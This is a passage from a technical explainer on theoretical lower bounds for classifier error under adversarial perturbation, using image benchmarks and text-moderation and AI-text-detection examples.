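With κ = 0.1, this is 55% of ε for an input of two numbers but about 0.05% of ε for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph. The lenient test therefore reduces accuracy very little for photographs. For image data, Zhang and Sun put the limit on accuracy under the lenient test more than 27 percentage points above the limit under the worst-case test. On CIFAR-10, the best training method they tested came within 0.2 points of the lenient test's limit.

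Their formula applies to numerical inputs, but a similar limit for text follows from the total variation distance. The overlap of an abusive text x and a benign text x' is 1 − TV(K_1(·|x), K_0(·|x')). The failure probabilities of the two texts add up to at least this overlap, so both can stay within a tolerance ρ only if the overlap is at most 2ρ. Random typing errors at 5% per character rarely turn "you rat" and "your cat" into the same string, and the overlap of the two texts is well below 1%. At a tolerance of 1%, they no longer conflict, and the 25% floor on the sum of the class risks disappears.

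### Estimating the floor from a sample

All these limits depend on the true class distributions, so testers can only estimate them from a sample. Zhang and Sun's ceiling also requires the probability of each label for each input.

Bhagoji and colleagues did this for pairs of image classes, using 2,000 training images from each class. They measured the distance between every pair of images from different classes, marked the pairs that the adversary could make identical, and computed the best matching. The classifiers they trained to resist attacks made more errors than the floor, and the gap grew with the budget. In one test on CIFAR-10, the floor was zero until the adversary could change each colour value by more than 0.2 of its range. The defences of the time worked only up to about 0.1, so unavoidable conflicts in the sample did not cause their errors.

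A tester could do the same with edit distance, but the estimate would usually be too low. Suppose both classes consist of long messages drawn from the same distribution. The true floor is a 50% error rate, but a sample of 2,000 messages from each class may contain no two messages within a few edits of each other, which gives an estimate of zero. On average, the estimated floor is no higher than the true one, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance patterns in it. A particular sample can still give an estimate that is too high. If a tester draws four texts from each class in the eight-text example and happens to get "you rat" and "your cat" twice each, the estimate is 1/4 instead of 1/8.

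For numerical inputs, the lowest achievable worst-case risk can also change abruptly. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example with three equally common classes, each concentrated at a single point. The adversary can move the points just far enough to bring all three to the same place, so every classifier has a worst-case risk of at least 2/3. Moving one of the points even slightly farther away puts it out of the adversary's reach and lowers this minimum to 1/3.

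The same example shows why problems with more than two classes need their own formula. Applying the two-class formula to each pair of classes gives a floor of 1/2 instead of 2/3. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) discusses methods that match all the classes at once.

Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so a small error in the estimated probabilities of strings causes only a small error in the estimate of the lowest achievable error rate. However, there are far too many possible strings to estimate their probabilities well. Kim and Kwon avoid abrupt jumps in this minimum by replacing the fixed limit on perturbation size with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance. But for inputs with d ≥ 3 dimensions, their general bound on the extra risk from learning on n samples shrinks only as n^(−1/d). Halving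 the bound in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many samples.

### When the label does not stay fixed

The formula uses corrupted-instance risk, so "your rat" counts as abusive if it began as "you rat" and as benign if it began as "your cat". A moderator who judges only the words would give "your rat" one correct label. Error-region risk uses that label, and under it there is no such lower bound on error. The 20-edit budget above also makes classification impossible only because, under corrupted-instance risk, an insult rewritten as a compliment still counts as an insult.

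The lower bound on error is a genuine limit when edits cannot change the true class, as with a detector of AI-written text. If a student and a model both answer a question with "It depends on the context", the detector will be wrong about one of them even without any edits.
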